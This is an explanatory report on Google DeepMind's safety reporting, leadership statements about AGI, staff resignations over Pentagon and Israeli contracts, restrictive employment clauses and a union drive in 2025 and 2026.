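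TechCrunch collected objections from outside researchers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought AGI was too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. The paper's threshold partly addresses her objection, but there is no agreed test for it. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta doubted that AI could improve itself in a runaway loop, because nobody had seen it work. The Argon report's finding of partial automation has weakened that objection but not refuted it. Sandra Wachter of Oxford thought a more realistic danger was models learning from other models' inaccurate output. Her concern falls mostly under mistakes, a risk category the authors had set aside.

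A day before the paper came out, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said that "strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo and that authors needed approval from more colleagues. One researcher could not imagine the lab today releasing the transformer paper, the 2017 Google research behind nearly all modern chatbots. Staff also said managers had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear it would look like retaliation against OpenAI.

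The lab replied that it publishes hundreds of papers a year and that its policies let its teams contribute to the wider field. It denied blocking papers on security flaws, which it says it publishes after giving the affected company time to fix them. Its release of a 145-page safety paper the next day supports this account, at least for safety work that gives rivals no advantage. But staff said the lab held work back to protect its commercial advantage and reputation, and a paper that made Gemini look unsafe would raise both concerns. Outsiders see only what the lab publishes, so they can't tell how often it holds back such work.

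### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On 2 April, the day of the AGI paper, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the lab had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published one. Although anyone could already use the model, Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.

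Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. Google said it was inaccurate to claim that it had broken its promises. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, includes the same timetable. The lab published the full technical report in June, when the model left preview.

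On 29 August 2025, TIME published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer known for her work on children's online safety. They wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". In Seoul, the companies had promised to be open about their risk assessments and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in testing.

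Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. But it confirmed to TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release.

Google's defence is consistent with the wording of the commitments, which set no deadline for publication and allow companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. It is weaker when judged by their purpose, because people need a safety report when they start to use a model, and government testers who get the model after its public release can only find problems that the public is already exposed to. Google could also decide how long to call a model experimental, and therefore when it had to publish a report.

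### Reports since then

The lab has since published safety documents for its leading models much more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day of the model's release, and a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month. The lab published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, that model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The lab still published only one full report per model family. In July, its frontier safety page still listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

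Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that by 1 October 2026 Google was giving it, with fewer restrictions, to vetted security specialists who look for flaws in software. The model card and the lab's safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), are both dated 13 October. A footnote in the framework lets the lab skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its governance body agrees. Staged access sensibly gives defenders a head start, but it also revives the 2025 question of when a release is public enough to need a report. The successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

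Outside assessments put the lab in the middle of the field. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is part of an index by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It rated the detail on chemical and biological testing as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which had more than ten evaluations reported. It found none from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The index as a whole gave Google DeepMind a C− that summer and a C in December. The AI Agent Index, an academic record of what developers disclose, noted that Google mentioned outside testers of the Gemini app without naming them. The GovAI review of April's framework gave no grade, but its main complaint was also limited outside accountability.

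In a report on an OpenAI model, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio mentioned that Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every human expert who took its test of practical virology. The framework's level for biological weapons depends on how much extra harm a person could do with the model's help. No exam measures that directly, so the score does not prove that the model had reached that level, and someone at the lab has to judge how much danger it implies. The Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so readers no longer have to rely only on the lab's own judgement, as they did when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

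## Hassabis's warnings, a former communications head's criticism and limits on staff speech, 2025 to 2026

Few people will read a 90-page safety report. Most of what the public hears from Google DeepMind about AGI comes from interviews with Demis Hassabis, who has given many since winning the Nobel Prize.

### Hassabis on timing, odds and pace

In January 2025 Hassabis told the Big Technology podcast that AGI was probably three to five years away. Two months later he told reporters in London that it would take five to ten. The two forecasts are closer than they look, since the first range ends in 2030 and the second begins then. On Lex Fridman's podcast that July he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, and he gave much the same odds at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He also sets a demanding test for AGI, which is that it should be able to work out general relativity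 from what Einstein knew at the time.

Hassabis has sometimes sounded more excited about AGI than his numerical forecasts would suggest. He has said humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows. In his August 2026 memo about becoming chair, he called AGI "close at hand". He gave no date or probability with either phrase, so outsiders can't tell whether he has shortened his forecast or just become more enthusiastic.

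Hassabis told Fridman that any precise figure for the risk of catastrophe would be meaningless, but that the risk was "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim said the odds of human extinction were "not zero". Ibrahim was the lab's first chief operating officer and became its first chief AI readiness officer earlier that year, according to Fortune (2026).

Hassabis gives a percentage for the chance that AGI will be built, but describes the danger only as "not zero". He has a fair reason for caution, because nobody has data on how often AGI destroys civilisations. Nobody has data on how often labs succeed in building AGI either, though he might reply that he can at least extrapolate from progress so far. Even so, "not zero" could mean one in a million or one in three, and a government would respond very differently to each.

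Hassabis has been franker than most executives about the pace of AI development. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. At Davos he said that slower progress would give society a better chance of getting AGI right, and told Bloomberg that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

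Hassabis's offer to stop if everyone else does depends on a very large condition. A month later, at an international AI summit in Delhi, he called for "smart regulation" and urgent research into AI's dangers, while the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. Hassabis can reasonably argue that a lab that stopped alone would only give the lead to less careful rivals, but his offer has so far not required Google to give up anything. The company released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks of each other that autumn.

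Two of the lab's researchers drew a harsher conclusion and resigned in September 2026. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing research on preventing misalignment. Josh Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) described the warnings as part of a public alarm that had grown since Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, spoke out the week before. The researchers' view of the danger is close to the extinction statement that Hassabis signed in 2023, but they disagree with him about whether someone who believes that statement should keep building AI.

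### "Half the story"

Dex Hunter-Torricke, the lab's former head of communications, thinks the public has heard too little about a different set of dangers. "I only told half the story," he told TIME in February 2026, calling this a personal failing. Perrigo (2026) opened an *In the Loop* column in the magazine's print edition with the same admission.

The half he says he left out is mostly social and political. He expects vastly more powerful AI within a decade, bringing mass job losses, geopolitical upheaval and environmental damage. He thinks technology leaders play down the chance that AI will erode democracy and increase inequality while giving a few executives unprecedented wealth and power. He also thinks they have no strategy for any of this, saying "There is no plan." He said that when Hassabis and other AI leaders were asked about the future, they gave examples such as nuclear fusion,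 new materials, travel to the stars and cures for all diseases, and that these seemed to be the extent of their planning.

The lab replied that it has always told a balanced story, a claim that is easier to defend for some risks than for others. Hassabis has warned about bioweapons and systems beyond human control since at least 2023, and the lab has published a long technical paper on misuse and misalignment. But that paper set aside structural risks, the category closest to Hunter-Torricke's worries. In the same Guardian interview, Hassabis did predict upheaval ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Predicting this without proposing anything for the people who lose their jobs is close to what Hunter-Torricke means by having no plan.

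His best evidence is probably the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which he worked on for the lab. He told TIME that technology companies had pushed to focus it on "speculative and technical risks", and that this narrowed the final document to a few nonbinding, technocratic agreements. He was also angry that companies, including Google, had tempted officials with economic opportunity while arguing that it was too early for onerous rules. He blamed governments as well, for failing to grasp how serious the occasion was. Google responded that the summit had produced frameworks that the company still builds on, as well as important conversations about safety.

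The agenda was narrow. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other critics complained in an open letter just before the summit that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. It is less clear that the companies narrowed it. The British government announced in September 2023 that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. By then ministers had been talking to the labs for months, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in May. The companies may well have shaped the agenda, but Hunter-Torricke gave TIME no example of how.

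The former communications head may not be free to give specifics. He declined to discuss them with TIME, saying he had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had no intention of breaking it. He therefore criticises the industry as a whole, but makes an exception for Hassabis, his former boss, whom he called "very responsible as a leader". He also said Hassabis shouldn't be the one to design the new economy, because that choice should not belong to the labs. If he is right, the lab's lack of a plan is partly to its credit, and governments are at least as responsible for the failure.

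TIME had doubts about Hunter-Torricke's motives. He kept quiet for years while well paid, then spoke up while launching a nonprofit, writing a book and considering a run for Parliament. Some of the nonprofit's money came from Tom Hunter, a wealthy businessman whose niece he had married. TIME also found his programme vague. He dismissed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as unworkable at scale but had no alternative, and TIME called his organisation's agenda mostly "a plan to make a plan". Hunter-Torricke replied that people should want someone who understands how these companies operate. His motives don't settle whether he is right about jobs or democracy, but they matter more for what he says about Bletchley, where much depends on his word.

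### Weapons and the Pentagon

Hunter-Torricke was angriest about the war in Gaza, which he thought the industry had ignored while it talked about "AI risks" in the abstract. The lab's staff have protested most about Google's military work.

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises on 4 February 2025, the day the lab published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, justified the new principles in a company blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human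 rights. Hassabis and Manyika's argument for working with democratic armies is serious, but it does not explain why such work could no longer exclude weapons.

Late in April 2026, Google agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Under a restriction described in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, the Pentagon is not to use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. This could mean a ban, or permission for both uses once someone decides that the oversight is appropriate.

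More than 600 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai opposing the deal. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). By then, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

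Alex Turner, a research scientist who co-wrote the lab's April 2025 paper on AGI safety, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. His campaign began in January 2026 with a narrower aim. He recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he objected to Google selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security after the department's officers shot people dead. For the Pentagon deal, he wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says a leading military-law expert praised. He asked Jeff Dean, then the lab's chief scientist, to lead a review body, but Dean did not champion the idea. Turner then messaged Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, posted on Substack under the name turntrout, he says they did not deal with it before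 Google signed.

Turner's sharpest point concerns a separate pledge that Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind itself made in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the people who made it should now explain themselves, renounce it or resign. The contract does not prove that they have broken the pledge, because nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the military does with the models. But when the deal became public, Turner wrote that Google had confirmed it "can't veto usage". If Turner is right, Hassabis cannot ensure that the Pentagon's use of the models is consistent with his pledge.

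Turner also reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That is true of the period since February 2025, but anyone who remembered the 2018 version would find it misleading. Turner concedes in the preface to a version for an AI safety forum, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, that he defied the company and did not win.

Google told the BBC in October 2026 that it follows a consistent process for all public sector contracts and checks them against its acceptable use policies and AI principles (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned from the lab earlier that month, told the BBC that this oversight was not meaningful enough for classified work or for developing superintelligence safely later. His argument ties the military dispute to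 AGI, because a company that cannot see how one customer uses today's models has little practice in controlling far more capable ones.

### The lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 and talked to the BBC although her contract forbade it. She had worked on AI to route electricity more efficiently, the kind of project the lab likes to show the public. She describes her role as part of the company's "ethics washing" in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026). She left over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and the Pentagon agreement finally prompted her to resign. Since 2025 she had also been protesting inside the lab against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to Israel. Google maintains that its work with Israel is not directed at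 highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

Liguori differs from the researchers who left in September. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not work for a company that would help kill people. She thinks the greatest danger may come from AI that works exactly as designed. That danger would not be misalignment, and a government customer would not consider it misuse.

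Her account, though it is only one employee's, also supports Hunter-Torricke on a point that Google disputed. He had said that raising concerns internally about the company's business with Israel was "essentially off the table". Google called this false and said employees were welcome to express their views. Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting. She said that when she shared news articles about it on internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language".

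After she left, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar terms. The Washington Post reported on 3 November that it had seen a contract with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids an employee to criticise the employer. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of that report, the obligation continues indefinitely after the employee leaves. The clause goes further than a non-disclosure agreement like Hunter-Torricke's, which protects confidential information, because it can also cover an opinion based entirely on public facts.

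The Post has little evidence of how widely the clause applies. It examined one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously, and nobody has published how many people the clause binds. However, dozens of staff joined an internal discussion, where some compared the terms to George Orwell's *1984*.

Google has since told employees that it does not apply the restriction to people who have left. It also recently removed the part that applies after employment ends from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts still contain that part, and staff want it removed from those too. They have a point, since later management could go back on an assurance but not on an amended contract. Current employees, including new hires, are still under the restriction while they work there.

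A Google spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company points to its internal channels for raising concerns, which may be the best place to report a faulty test but don't help the public learn about it. One of the anonymous employees thought the clause worked even if no court would uphold it. In that case, the employee said, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

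British law limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void if it stops a worker from making a "protected disclosure", even after they leave the job. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows a specific kind of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a threat to someone's health or safety, and that revealing it serves the public interest. Someone who goes to a newspaper must usually also have raised the matter with their employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and they must not act for personal gain.

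So a researcher would have a strong case if they could show that the lab had hidden a dangerous test result from a regulator, but a much weaker one if they simply believed that Google was racing recklessly towards AGI or that a lawful military contract was immoral. Most of these critics want to give the second kind of warning. A tribunal may have to decide part of this question. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes a claim by a lab engineer who handed out flyers and emailed colleagues about the abandoned weapons promise. He argues that this made him a whistleblower and that Google dismissed him unfairly. Google concluded that he had resigned, and the lab disputes his account.

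The clause has not silenced everyone. Chughtai, Engels, Kirsch and Turner all criticised the lab or warned about AI in public before the Post's report. Some current employees also speak openly about risk, among them Mary Phuong, who led the lab's papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities and stealth. But an employee can say that AI might be catastrophic without disparaging Google, as Hassabis does. Saying that Google in particular is handling the danger badly is much riskier, and most people who have done so under their own names resigned first.

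Other staff have turned to collective bargaining. In May 2026 the lab's British workers began campaigning for a union, potentially the first at a frontier AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a WIRED report. A union officer complained that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a spokesman for the lab, said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith. The law would oblige the company to respect the result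 of a ballot.
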